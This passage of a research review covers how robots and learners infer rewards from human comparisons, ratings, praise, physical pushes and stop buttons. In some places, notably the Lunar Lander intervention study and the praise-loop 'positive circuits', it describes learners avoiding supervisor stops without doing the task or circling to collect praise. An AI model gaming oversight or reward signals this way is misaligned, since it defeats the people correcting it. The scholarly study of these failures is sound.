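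*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge how good the decisions were but the learner assumes they are adding up rewards. The learner then treats the loss from a bad decision as part of the reward for the action itself. In the original room, going straight across loses 8 points compared with the best route, so the learner gives it a penalty of 8 points. This does no harm while the room stays the same. If the owner removes the rug, going straight across becomes the best route, but the learned reward still penalises it.

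The distinction between these standards matters less for most language models. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) notes that language model training mostly treats each answer as a single decision, which makes the standards nearly equivalent. The distinction should matter more for systems that act over many steps.

### When a "wrong" preference may be right

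Cao and colleagues also asked five volunteers to compare clips of a simulated robot arm opening a window. The interface showed each clip's total reward to help volunteers when they were unsure. In comparisons like the one shown in the paper, most volunteers preferred the clip with the lower total, because a high-scoring movement can look clumsy or indirect. Cao and colleagues give no counts, so it is unclear how often this happened.

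Measured against the benchmark's reward, these answers are systematic errors. But the benchmark's designers wrote that reward to get a window open, and people who live with a robot may also care how it moves. If the volunteers cared about that, their answers were correct and the reward was incomplete, whereas if they only wanted the window open, they mistook smooth movement for progress. They could see the totals and overrode them, so they seem at least as likely to have preferred smooth movement as to have misread it.

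Settling the question would take a different kind of clip. Researchers could show people two complete attempts that open the window equally fast, one smooth and one clumsy. A preference for the smooth one would be about style, because there would be no difference in progress to misjudge. Comparing a smooth failure with a clumsy success would then show how much people will give up for style.

People may also deliberately answer against their own judgement. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people who believed their answers would shape a learning system sometimes did this to teach it norms they wanted it to have.

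### Training raters to fit the model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change how people answer instead of changing the learner's model to fit people. They used the delivery game, taught participants its reward function, and compared each treated group with an untreated one. In the simplest experiment, with about 40 people per group, the screen showed each clip's total reward or its regret. Participants' answers became more consistent with whichever number they saw, and the learned reward functions generally improved. This was only a proof of concept, because calculating either number requires the reward function that the learner is supposed to find.

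In another experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained groups of ten people to judge by either regret or summed rewards. Both groups followed their standard more closely than untrained people did. Training in regret led to better learned rewards, but training in summed rewards led to worse ones, which the researchers attribute to the information that summed rewards leave out. Making people's answers fit the learner's model more closely therefore doesn't help if the model assumes the wrong standard.

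The training also transferred unevenly to a new game with different rewards. People trained to add up rewards still did so more than the untrained group, but training in regret made no significant difference to how well people's answers fitted the regret model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret tired people out. There was also less room for improvement, since untrained people's answers already fitted the regret model better than the answers of people trained to add up rewards fitted the summed-reward model. Even so, both kinds of training improved the rewards learned from people's answers in the new game.

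Rewording the question takes less effort but had small effects. With nine people per group, "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers slightly towards summed reward, while "Which path reflects better decision-making?" did not significantly change how well the answers fitted regret. In a version of the game with random teleports, a question meant to focus people on expected outcomes instead moved them significantly towards judging decisions.

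These participants were pursuing a reward the researchers had given them, so nobody had to set aside their own wishes to follow the instructions. Outside the laboratory, raters might have to. For example, a rater who has learned to add up the rewards within each clip should prefer the car that is about to hit the wall over the one that escapes with a scrape.

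## Ratings and approval signals

People can rate an attempt on its own, so they can give a bad attempt a low rating even if it is better than another. But they have to set their own standards, which differ between people and change over time. Live praise and punishment have the same problem, and the agent is also learning while people score it.

### From a grade to a training target

The simplest method treats the grade as a number. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, rescaled grades from 1 to 7 to lie between 0 and 1, then trained a reward model to minimise

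loss = (predicted grade − person's grade)²

If several people grade the same answer, the prediction with the smallest loss is their average grade.

Another method treats grades as classes, such as "bad", "ok" and "good". White, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, place each trajectory's predicted total reward, R, on a scale from 0 to 1 and divide the scale into classes. The probability that a person picks the class between boundaries a and b is

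P(class from a to b) ∝ exp(−k · (R − a) · (R − b))

Like β, k measures how consistent the person is. The formula makes small grading errors more likely than large ones. For example, with five equally wide classes and a k of 30, a trajectory in the exact middle of the scale gets the middle grade 62% of the time, each neighbouring grade 19% of the time and each extreme grade 0.5% of the time.

The two methods are more alike than they look. If the classes are equally wide and their boundaries are fixed, the best-fitting R is the one whose average predicted grade matches the average grade people gave. In both, a slip from the top grade to the bottom does more damage than a slip to the next grade down. *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) trains on the class and the number together, assuming that people's ratings reflect both.

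A grade also records the size of a difference, which a single comparison doesn't. Suppose routes A, B and C deserve grades of 8, 3 and 2 out of 10, with the same gaps of 5 and 1 as in the earlier gamble. If 20% of the grades are random clicks, which average 5.5, the average grades become 7.5, 3.5 and 2.7. Both gaps shrink by a fifth, so the robot still correctly prefers a 25% chance of A and a 75% chance of C to the certainty of B. With 20% of comparisons flipped, it turned the gamble down. This advantage depends on people using each step of the scale to mean the same amount.

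### Two raters with different scales

Suppose Ana and Ben agree about the routes across the room with the rug, but Ana grades them from 3 to 7 and Ben grades each one three points higher, from 6 to 10.

| Route | Ana's grade | Ben's grade |
|---|---|---|
| All the way round | 7 | 10 |
| Cutting the corner | 6 | 9 |
| Straight across | 3 | 6 |

Ben grades every route three points higher than Ana does. If Ana grades the way round and Ben grades cutting the corner, cutting the corner wins by 9 to 7, even though it is the worse route. If either of them grades or compares both routes, the offset cancels and the way round wins by one point. Ben's grade for the straight route can't exceed Ana's grade for the way round, because those routes are at least three points apart and a three-point offset reverses only smaller gaps.

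The harm from strict or generous raters depends on who grades what. If many raters grade each route and researchers assign them at random, the strict and generous ones mostly balance out. But if Ben is generous and grades all the videos of one type of route, he raises that type's score every time, and collecting more of his grades won't help. Subtracting each person's average grade removes their offset only if everyone saw equally good routes. If Ana saw only the way round and Ben saw only the straight route, both routes would average zero.

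### Drift, bunching and ceilings

If a person's standard shifts, their ratings can differ as if two people had given them. White and colleagues list inconsistency from fatigue and wandering attention as an open problem. Rising expectations could be worse when a robot learns during the session. If its routes improve by two points while the rater's standard also rises by two, the grades stay flat despite the progress. Shuffling a fixed set of videos makes drift behave more like random noise. But a robot in training hasn't produced its later routes yet, so researchers would have to mix old videos in with the new ones.

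People also bunch their grades near the top of the scale. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, about 80% of language model answers got more than 4 out of 7. People gave many of them a 7, whereas GPT-3.5-Turbo rarely gave a 7 and mostly chose 5 or 6. Two answers with a 7 may differ a lot in quality, but the learner gets the same signal for both. This is most harmful when a system has to choose among its best answers, because those are the ones the scale doesn't separate. Errors in grading an answer that deserves a 7 can also only lower its grade, so they don't cancel out.

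A finer scale helps only up to a point. One researcher on White's team rated a simulated running robot using two to eight rating classes, and training worked better with three to seven classes than with two or eight. The test used one rater and three runs per setting, so the best number of classes could easily differ for other people.

### Keeping only the order of the grades

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) avoids the problem of uneven steps by using only the order of the grades. At each training step, the method draws one trajectory from each grade, ranks them by predicted reward, and penalises the mean squared difference between rank and grade. If trajectories with grades 1, 2 and 0 have predicted ranks 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. Ordinary ranks change in jumps, so the method uses a smoothed version that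 training can adjust gradually.

The step from 6 to 7 no longer has to mean as much as the step from 9 to 10, but the learner loses direct information about the size of differences. Kharyal and colleagues show that the method recovers the right order despite noisy grades if better trajectories still get higher grades on average. Their analysis leaves out the randomness of the draws, which could matter when a grade is rare. Some participants in their study gave a particular grade to only one trajectory. That trajectory appears in every draw, while each of 40 trajectories that share a grade appears in about one draw in 40. A trajectory given a rare grade by mistake could therefore have a large influence.

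The study had eight participants, seven of them with expertise in computing. They graded videos of a simulated arm reaching for a target, a one-legged robot hopping, or both, and used between 4 and 12 grades. Robots trained on these grades averaged a score of 1,410 at hopping with the new method, compared with 724 with White and colleagues' method. The new method also did better on the reaching task.

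Participants often gave different grades to trajectories with similar benchmark scores. Kharyal and colleagues interpret this as evidence of preferences that the benchmark doesn't capture. That is plausible, but inconsistent grading would produce much the same pattern. Having people grade some videos twice would help distinguish the two explanations. The researchers trained separate reward functions on each participant's grades, so the results don't show how well the method handles a dataset that combines grades from different people.

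### When ratings and comparisons disagree

White and colleagues had 20 people train simulated robots with ratings and with comparisons, for 30 minutes each. People gave about 14 ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons, although each comparison covered two videos. Ratings worked about as well as comparisons on one of the two tasks with a benchmark score, and as well or better on the other. But one participant's ratings produced a running robot that scored below −10, while every other training run ended above zero. Ratings did consistently better when White and colleagues compared only the top three participants, but that comparison leaves out the failures that matter most for robustness. Participants could give only two grades, so the study didn't test whether a finer scale gives ratings an advantage.

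Ratings had a clearer advantage in simulations by Kharyal and colleagues. With error-free feedback, their rating-based method reached higher final scores in four of six tasks than methods that learned from the same number of comparisons.

Bansal and colleagues tested whether grades and pairwise comparisons agree. Thirteen people graded answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model, and 13 others compared the same answers in pairs. GPT-3.5-Turbo did both tasks. The researchers then converted the grades into preferences, counting equal grades as ties.

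| Ratings and comparisons gave | People, 500 pairs | GPT-3.5-Turbo, 42,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The same verdict | 41% | 42% |
| A tie in one and a winner in the other | 45% | 49% |
| Opposite winners | 14% | 9% |

The two methods disagreed in 59.4% of cases for people and 58% for the model, but most of these disagreements involved ties. When both methods picked a winner, they picked opposite ones in 34% of cases for people and 38% for the model. These rates are still high, since choosing at random would produce 50%.

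Some of the human disagreement probably came from using different people for the two tasks. Even among those who compared answers, one person agreed with the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, counting a case as half an agreement when only one side called a tie. GPT-3.5-Turbo changed its choice in 47% of pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the answers, and they recorded these cases as ties.

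The annotators' explanations suggest that they also focused on different things when comparing answers than when rating them separately. In one example, the instructions asked for a fill-in-the-blank question that met a long list of requirements, and neither answer met them all. Two of the three people who compared the answers preferred the second, one because it made more sense and the other because it was less boring. The people who rated each answer separately checked it against the requirements, and they gave the first answer 4, 4 and 5 and the second 2, 1 and 2. Neither group was clearly mistaken, since they seem to have used different criteria.

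The type of feedback used for evaluation also affected which training method looked best. Bansal and colleagues trained reward models on GPT-3.5-Turbo's feedback and used them to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared the results with answers from a reference model, training on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and training on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people graded the results instead, the gains were 4.3 points for comparisons and 5 for ratings. The difference under grading is small, but a developer who tested only with comparisons would have seen a large advantage for comparison training that didn't appear when people graded the answers.

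### Praise and punishment during training

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006), 18 people taught a simulated robot to bake a cake by sending it rewards between −1 and 1. On average, 69.8% of each person's rewards were positive. Most people already favoured praise in the first quarter of training, well before the robot behaved correctly, so the robot's progress can't explain the bias. Some participants believed that praise worked better. Others may have stopped punishing the robot because it didn't visibly react. Thomaz and colleagues proposed having the robot undo an action after a punishment.

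A learner that treats praise as reward may collect more by prolonging the task than by finishing it. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), 39 people trained virtual dogs to follow a path to a house and stay out of the garden, scoring individual steps from −1 to 1. Scores from 36 of them added up to a net reward for a loop along the path and back to the start through the garden. The average was +1.20 per lap, so a dog that maximised reward could circle forever. When 37 people trained a single dog over time, 24 still rewarded the loop.

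Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, use the term "positive circuits" for loops that earn an agent more praise than criticism, and they examine two remedies. One is to have the agent count only the feedback on its next step, so future laps have no value to it. The other is to return the agent to the start whenever it reaches the goal and let it keep collecting praise. Suppose people give +1 for a correct step and −1 for a wrong one, and a six-step lap contains four correct steps and two wrong ones. The lap earns 2 points, or a third of a point per step. The agent can earn more by circling than by reaching the goal if praise ends there, but if it starts again after each arrival, it earns more by walking correctly, which brings a full point per step.

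Neither remedy is enough if people praise the wrong steps. Ho and colleagues found that 17 of the 39 participants tended to praise any step along the path, even a step away from the house. Walking back and forth then earns as much as going home, and a short-sighted dog has no reason to prefer either direction. Ho and colleagues suggest reading praise as "that was right" instead of as reward to collect. This removes the incentive to walk back and forth, but the learner would still take praise for a step away from the house as approval of that step.

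A robot can also apply praise to the wrong action. In the cake task, 15 of the 18 participants rewarded an empty bowl or tray on the shelf, apparently to get the robot to use it next, but the robot treated the reward as feedback on what it had already done. Reaction time causes a similar error. MacGlashan and colleagues put the usual delay at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, during which a robot that decides every 33 milliseconds makes between 6 and 24 more decisions.

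### Praise relative to current skill

Because people's scores in their dog-training experiment depended on how the dog had behaved before, MacGlashan and colleagues model feedback as the advantage of an action:

advantage = value of the action − average value of what the learner currently does

In the room with the rug, this gives:

| Robot's usual route | Route it tries | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
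| Straight across (2) | Cutting the corner (9) | +7 |
| Cutting the corner (9) | All the way round (10) | +1 |
| All the way round (10) | Cutting the corner (9) | −1 |

A learner that treats praise as a fixed measure of quality records +7 for cutting the corner and +1 for going all the way round, so it ranks the worse route higher. Cutting the corner later gets −1, but its average is still +3.

As a remedy, MacGlashan and colleagues propose COACH, an algorithm that treats praise as a reason for the robot to do something more often than it does now. The +1 therefore moves the robot from cutting the corner to going all the way round. If feedback matches the advantage, COACH converges to behaviour that small changes can't improve, though a very different behaviour might still be better. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves convergence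 for a variant of COACH. COACH also tolerates one form of positive bias. If someone adds the same amount of praise to every action in a given situation, the extra praise cancels out on average because it encourages all the actions equally.

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with TAMER, an earlier method that estimates how much praise each action deserves and picks the action with the highest estimate. They used many rapid rewards to teach a real robot to stay still near a ball, then to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects present, it correctly stayed still. But when the trainer gave it a single, smaller reward for staying, TAMER lowered its estimate for that action and the robot drove forward. COACH avoids this because any praise for staying makes staying more likely. The trainer was one of the researchers, who knew how to use the method well.

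COACH still depends on people knowing how good the learner is and scoring it accordingly. People seem able to judge the learner's skill, at least in simple tasks. When Ho and colleagues asked people to judge their dog's ability after each day of training, the judgements correlated at 0.93 with its actual skill. It is less certain that people score the learner accordingly. In the experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues, people punished a dog for repeating its usual mediocre route, although the advantage of repeating it is zero. Punishment may help there by encouraging the dog to try something else, but if people are just as impatient with a route that can't be improved, they could make the dog unlearn the right behaviour.

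## Physical corrections

A robot can learn from praise whether an action was good, but not what it should have done instead. Someone who pushes the robot's arm gives it a direction in which to improve. But an arm with seven joints is hard to push accurately, and a push often changes things the person wanted to leave alone.

### From the push to the reward

In *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021), Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues developed a way for a robot to learn from a push while still doing the task. In their running example, a robot arm carries a cup of coffee too high above a table, and a person pushes the arm down.

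The robot first extends the push into a whole trajectory by bending its planned one:

bent trajectory = planned trajectory + μ · A⁻¹ · push

The number μ sets how far a push of a given strength bends the path. The matrix A ties each point to its neighbours, so they move together while the two ends stay fixed. In the version Losey and colleagues used, the displacement shrinks steadily towards both ends. If a push moves the middle of a ten-step path by 10 cm, the points on each side move by 8, 6, 4 and 2 cm. The displacements add up to 50 cm, of which the person directly caused 10 cm.

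The robot then adds up each feature along both trajectories. A feature is a measurable aspect of the task, such as the cup's height or tilt, and the reward is a weighted sum of the features. The robot updates its weights as follows:

new weights = old weights + α · (features of bent trajectory − features of planned trajectory)

Finally, it plans a new trajectory with the new weights and follows that one after the person lets go.

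The rule assumes that the bent trajectory is better than the planned one and that the true weights are probably close to the robot's initial guess. The learning rate α works much like β does elsewhere, since a robot with a higher α changes its estimate of the weights more after each push.

Ten people tried this method on a real robot arm. They needed less force and less time than with an arm that yielded to pushes but then returned to its original path.

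### When a push changes too much

Suppose the person wants the cup to be close to the table and upright, and the true weight of each feature is 0.5. The robot already has the right weight for uprightness, but its weight for closeness is 0. The person pushes the arm down and accidentally tilts the cup. The update rule treats the tilt as intentional, so it lowers the weight for uprightness. Losey and colleagues call this unintended learning.

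Their remedy is to update only the feature that changed most. The table compares this rule with updating all the features at once, for two pushes and an α of 1. Before either push, the robot's weights are 0.5 away from the true ones.

| Push | Change in closeness | Change in uprightness | Distance from true weights after updating both | After updating one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly clumsy | +0.4 | −0.2 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
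| Very clumsy | +0.2 | −0.3 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

Updating only the feature that changed most works better for the slightly clumsy push, because the robot ignores the tilt. It works worse for the very clumsy push, because the tilt is the largest change and the robot learns only from the mistake. Updating both features would still have brought the robot closer to the truth in that case. Which change counts as the largest also depends on how the designer scaled the features.

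Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *StROL*, derive a general condition for a push to reduce the error in the weights:

(length of the update)² < 2 · (error · update)

Here the error is the vector from the current weights to the true ones, and the dot is the dot product. The update has to point roughly towards the true weights and must not overshoot them by too much. If the weight for closeness should rise by 0.5, an update of 0.9 still helps, but an update of 1.2 leaves the weight further from its true value than before. Someone who keeps pushing too hard can make a robot alternate between avoiding a pitcher and approaching it.

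Losey and colleagues compared the two update rules in a simulation where the person wanted the cup closer to the table and didn't care how close it came to their body. When the simulated person pushed perfectly, both rules gave the same result. When the person pushed noisily and also tended to pull the cup towards their body, they had to correct the robot during 5.24 timesteps on average if it updated all features at once, and 3.56 if it updated one at a time. The pull towards the body was a systematic error, but the one-feature rule could filter it out, presumably because it was usually smaller than the push towards the table.

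The results with real users were more mixed. Twelve people corrected a robot that carried a cup too high and, in a second task, also held it at the wrong angle. When the weights for height and angle were both wrong, updating one feature at a time produced a more accurate reward function. When only the height was wrong, the one-feature rule protected the weight for the cup's angle but left the weight for distance from the table less accurate. Some pushes may have tilted the cup more than they lowered it, in which case the robot learned nothing from them about the table. In both tasks, the rule led to fewer updates in the wrong direction, and people felt less need to undo what the robot had learned. But it didn't significantly reduce the time or force they used to make corrections.

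Losey and colleagues told participants which rule the robot was using. People who knew that the robot would learn only one thing from each push could plan their pushes accordingly, so the rule might do worse with people who don't know how the robot learns.

### Correcting something the robot has no feature for

Both rules assume that the person is correcting something the robot can represent. If the robot has a feature for height but none for the cup's angle, and the person turns the cup upright, any accidental change in height will look like the purpose of the push.

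Bobu and colleagues, whose learner inferred a low β from demonstrations it couldn't explain, developed a faster version of this check for pushes. The robot compares the person's effort (the squared force of the push) with the least effort that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

estimated β = k / (2λ · (actual effort − least effort))

Here k is the number of directions in which the person can push, and λ is how much the person is assumed to dislike effort. Suppose the robot knows only about height, and someone pushes with 3 units of force sideways and 1 unit down. The effort is 3² + 1² = 10. Pushing straight down with 1 unit would have lowered the arm just as much with an effort of 1, so 9 of the 10 seem wasted. If the person pushes 3 units down and 1 sideways, only 1 of the 10 seems wasted, and the estimated β is nine times as high.

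The robot then scales its update by p, the probability that its features can explain the push:

new weights = old weights + α · p · (change in features)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary update, and when p is 0, the robot ignores the push. To find out how p depends on the estimated β, Bobu and colleagues recorded pushes from 12 people whose intentions they knew.

Another 12 people then tested the method by correcting either the height of a cup or its angle. In half of the tasks, the robot lacked the feature they were trying to correct. Each person worked with both a robot that estimated β and one that used a fixed β. When the feature was missing, estimating β led to lower regret (p = 0.001), and the robot's weights changed less. When the robot had the feature, neither measure differed significantly. People also noticed less unintended learning with the estimated β, but they didn't rate the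 robot as significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted, which makes sense because a robot that ignores a push about the cup's angle still doesn't learn about angles.

A low estimated β can also mean that the person is clumsy. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people gave more than 1,950 physical corrections, and those who pushed with more effort were only slightly more precise. Effort is therefore an unreliable clue to what someone meant. Mehta and colleagues point out that a robot that ignores pushes it can't explain may learn nothing from a very noisy person.

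Their own method, StROL, adjusts the update instead of discarding pushes. Before anyone uses the robot, a neural network trains on simulated clumsy pushes and learns to change the update so that more of these pushes satisfy the condition above. In a study with 12 people and three tasks, StROL had lower regret and shorter correction times than the one-feature rule and the method of Bobu and colleagues. With those two methods, some people corrected the robot for a long time with little success, and others gave up after a few pushes. But the designers had given StROL a list of likely preferences that covered two of the three tasks, which may explain part of its advantage. In simulations where people wanted something unexpected, StROL did about as well as the other methods.

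### Moving the objects instead of the robot

A robot can also be confidently wrong if a feature it knows about happens to change with one it lacks. Bobu and colleagues asked people to demonstrate keeping a cup away from their body. Some of the demonstrations also kept the cup away from a laptop, and from one of these the robot confidently inferred that the goal was to avoid the laptop.

*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) proposes that people correct the scene instead of the robot's motion. The person moves objects in a virtual version of the scene, while the robot repeats the same motion, until that motion is acceptable. If someone moves the laptop out of the way, the robot can't wrongly infer a preference about its speed, posture or path length, because none of these has changed.

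They tested the idea on a laptop that the robot should avoid and a cup beside it that it could ignore. When the corrections changed the robot's motion, all four models learned to avoid the area around both objects. When the corrections moved the laptop instead, one model learned nearly the right rule. This model received the position of the robot's hand relative to each object, so moving an object one way changed its input in the same way as moving the hand the other way. Two models that had to learn such relations themselves avoided too large an area, and an older method failed to connect the preference with the laptop.

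Ngui and colleagues created all the corrections themselves, so it is unknown how accurately other people would edit a scene. Someone could move the wrong object or move the right one much further than necessary. Edits also leave some ambiguity, because moving the laptop away from the robot's path also changes its distance from the cup and the edge of the table. Edits can't replace pushes when the person wants the robot to move differently, for example more slowly.

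### One correction as many comparisons

In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) assume only, as Larian and colleagues do, that a correction improves on what the robot was about to do. They match the corrected path with the robot's planned path at 30 points and treat each pair of points as a preference for the corrected path. They also learn from the moments before the person stepped in, assuming that the robot's behaviour was getting steadily worse.

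One study used 876 corrections from 120 people to test whether a learner could work out where a person wanted the robot to put an object. With 30 comparisons per correction, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the learner's answer and the right one was 0.07, against 0.70 when it compared the two paths only as wholes. Comparing whole paths can hide the place where they differ most. The method worked about as well for people whose corrections the learner hadn't seen in training.

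However, the learner had access to the true goals during training, and Wang and Fitzgerald haven't yet used the method to control a robot. The 30 comparisons also all come from a single correction, so one clumsy movement can make many of them wrong. A learner that treats them as independent evidence will be too confident.

### What starting from the robot's own path does to errors

A push only bends the path the robot had planned, which limits how much it can mislead the robot. Under the update rule of Losey and colleagues, one push can't change any weight by more than α if each feature's total lies between 0 and 1. A misclick in a comparison of very different trajectories can mislead the robot far more.

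Small errors can still add up. Ten pushes that each tilt the cup by 0.05 lower the weight for uprightness as much as one push that tilts it by 0.5. But the person standing next to the robot can see it start to tilt the cup and has a chance to correct it. People who label a fixed set of videos usually don't see what the robot has learned from their answers.

The same anchoring limits what the robot can learn from a push. Suppose the robot in the room with the rug plans to go straight across, which takes 6 steps, 4 of them on the rug. The owner pushes it onto a path with 7 steps, 3 of them on the rug. If that path is better, the penalty for a step on the rug must be more than 1 point. This rules out going straight across, but going all the way round is best only if the penalty is above 2 points, so the robot may cut the corner instead. A second push, from the corner-cutting path to the one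 all the way round, would show that the penalty is above 2 points. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) interprets a series of pushes together because they can reveal more than each push does separately.

Sometimes the first push even changes the reward in the wrong direction. If the robot plans to pass a laptop on the left and the person wants it to pass on the right, a push to the right may bend the path over the laptop. The update rule then increases the reward for being above the laptop, which the person wanted to avoid.

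*When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) relies less on the exact push. The robot uses people's corrections to decide in which directions it may adjust its movements and roughly how far, then finds the best adjustment by practising. It doesn't copy a push that went too far, but it needs a task reward to practise, so the method can't help when the person is trying to teach that reward.

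## Stop signals and the timing of interventions

A person who can't push a robot's arm accurately can still press a button that stops it. The stop halts what the robot is doing now, and it can also give the learner evidence about the reward. Designers can use the halt without the evidence. As Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) note in *The Off-Switch Game*, Orseau and Armstrong worked out conditions under which a learner can be interrupted and still find the best policy for its given reward function, as if nobody had interfered. When the learner does treat stops as evidence, a mistake can also affect later attempts:

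| Error | Effect on this attempt | Effect on the learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Late stop | Some of the harm has already happened | The blame falls on the wrong moment |
| Needless stop | A good attempt fails | Good behaviour receives a penalty |
| Missed stop | The harm continues | The learner takes silence for approval |

Suppose the robot goes straight across the room, with steps 2 to 5 on the rug. The owner sees it step onto the rug, but the robot takes four more steps before the owner can reach the button. The stop arrives at step 6, when the robot is on bare floor just short of the far side. A learner that penalizes the step at which the stop arrives will steer the robot away from its destination and attach no penalty to the rug.

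Missed stops can badly mislead a learner that assumes the person is always watching. Suppose a learner is trying to work out whether its owner minds it crossing a rug. Owners who mind stop 90% of the crossings they watch, and owners who don't mind needlessly stop 5%. If the learner assumes the owner is watching, each crossing without a stop multiplies the odds that the owner doesn't mind by 0.95/0.10, or 9.5, and five such crossings multiply the odds by about 77,000. But if the owner watches only a fifth of the time, five crossings without a stop should multiply the odds by only 2.6, and an owner who minds would let all five pass 37% of the time.

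A stop is 18 times as likely when the person minds what the learner is doing as when they don't. Inattention doesn't change this ratio, because it makes needed and needless stops rarer by the same factor. A learner that is unsure whether anyone is watching can therefore trust stops much more than silence.

### Avoiding stops without doing the task

The simplest way to learn from stops is to train the robot to avoid them by penalising each one. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, tried this in Lunar Lander with a simulated supervisor that stopped the craft whenever it descended too fast near the ground. When trained with RLIF, an existing method, the craft avoided the stops by staying away from the ground, so it never landed.

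The supervisor had made no mistake. Pronovost and colleagues explain the failure geometrically. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation. Together the points fill a polytope, a solid with flat sides. The expected rate of stops is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so it increases steadily in one direction. The policies with the fewest stops therefore lie at one extreme of the polytope, which may be a single corner, an edge or a whole side.

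If the supervisor stops every departure from the best behaviour, only the best policy is never stopped, so the robot can learn it just by avoiding stops. Many policies avoid stops when the supervisor stops only one kind of mistake. For example, an owner who stops the robot only when it is on the rug will never stop a robot that goes all the way round, which scores 10 points, or one that stands still, which scores 0, so more stops of the same kind can't show which of the two is better.

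Pronovost and colleagues' remedy, RIFT, starts from an earlier policy, for example one that imitates demonstrations, and trains the robot to maximise

−(stops) − ω · (divergence from the earlier policy)

When ω is small, the robot chooses the policy closest to its earlier behaviour among those that avoid stops, so a lander that already tries to land, though badly, will keep trying. The new policy provably never causes more stops than the earlier one, but it isn't guaranteed to do the task better. In one test, the earlier policy was constructed to have learned only from stops. It succeeded in nearly half of its attempts, and RIFT barely changed that rate, because the policy contained no further information about the task.

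They then added errors to the simulated stops and measured how often the trained robot succeeded:

| Error | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62–66% | 99% |
| Every stop 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Needless stops in 80% of good attempts | 47% | 92% |
| Needless stops in 99% of good attempts | 59% | 61% |
| 80% chance of missing a stop at each step that calls for one | 31% | 99% |
| 99% chance of missing a stop at each such step | 20% | 95% |

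Most of the RLIF figures are uncertain by about 20 percentage points, so the differences between them mean little, apart from the collapse when stops come late. RIFT's results are more precise. Needless stops harm it most because each one ends the attempt, and the learner never sees what would have come next. Missed stops only reduce the average penalty for bad behaviour.

The test with missed stops was also fairly easy. If a mistake lasts 100 steps and a supervisor has an independent 99% chance of missing each step, they still have a 63% chance of stopping the robot at some point, whereas a supervisor who leaves the room misses all 100 steps.

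RIFT's robustness also depends on how the learner records a stop. If the learner treats a stop as the end of the task, the robot loses any reward it could have earned afterwards. Pronovost and colleagues found that robots trained this way learned to avoid stops even when the stops carried no penalty, and their success rate collapsed. RIFT instead estimates the reward that would have followed the stop.

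A supervisor who is consistently too strict may do less harm than one who presses the button at random. When the simulated supervisor also stopped descents as fast as an expert's, RIFT learned to descend more slowly and sometimes circled back for another try. It could adapt because a slower landing was possible, but it could not have succeeded if the supervisor had objected to every landing.

### When people step in

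In most of these tests, the simulated supervisor reacted to single bad actions, but *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) found that people behave differently. Eight people supervised a simulated robot arm in three tasks, for about 200,000 steps in total, and took over when they thought it necessary. When they took over, the robot's actions were about as good as at other times, but its progress over the preceding steps had stalled or reversed.

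A rule based on recent progress caught 61% of the takeovers in data it had not seen, compared with 45% for a rule based on single actions. Only 17.5% of the moments it picked were real takeovers, compared with 11% for the other rule. Stalled progress explains the timing of takeovers better than a single bad action does, but it leaves most of that timing unexplained.

When people step in because nothing has been happening for a while, no single step is at fault. Their corrective actions are also an unreliable guide to what the robot should do. Teegavarapu and colleagues estimated that reaching the goal would take 3.16 times as long after a person's corrective action as after the best action, compared with 1.91 times as long after an action from an ordinary demonstration. In 30% of takeovers, the robot was further from success at the end than at the start.

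Their method therefore gives a small bonus to the person's actions during a takeover, and keeps that bonus from spreading to the steps just before the takeover, when the robot was failing. On two tasks for a two-armed robot, it succeeded in 50% and 70% of attempts, compared with 0% and 30% for the best competing method. But the method also receives a reward for completing the task, which can outweigh poor corrections in the long run, and a learner that has to infer the reward from interventions alone lacks this protection.

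People also step in late. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, analysed 3,585 corrections that 120 people made to a real robot arm as it put shapes into matching holes. Many participants waited until the arm had almost finished. Early corrections made up only 6.5% of the data, so the researchers did not analyse them separately. Some of this delay was probably reasonable, because the arm was sometimes aiming only slightly to one side of the right hole, which would have been hard to see while the arm was still far from it.

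Timing still helped a learner identify the intended hole before the correction was over, when combined with where people grabbed the arm and which way they first moved it. But when the researchers included the latest corrections, adding timing made the learner's predictions worse. An earlier study by the same team had found that people stepped in sooner, and sometimes needlessly, when the robot looked more competent. If that holds generally, needless stops are a systematic error that disproportionately affects good behaviour.

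### Learning from late stops

Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, give the example of a robot that veers off its path towards a tree. If the supervisor takes over just before the crash, the robot learns how to avoid trees at the last moment but not how to stay on the path. In a simulated walking task, they trained robots on equally large sets of early, average or late interventions. Robots trained on early interventions scored 4,165, compared with 3,714 for average timing and 3,343 for late interventions.

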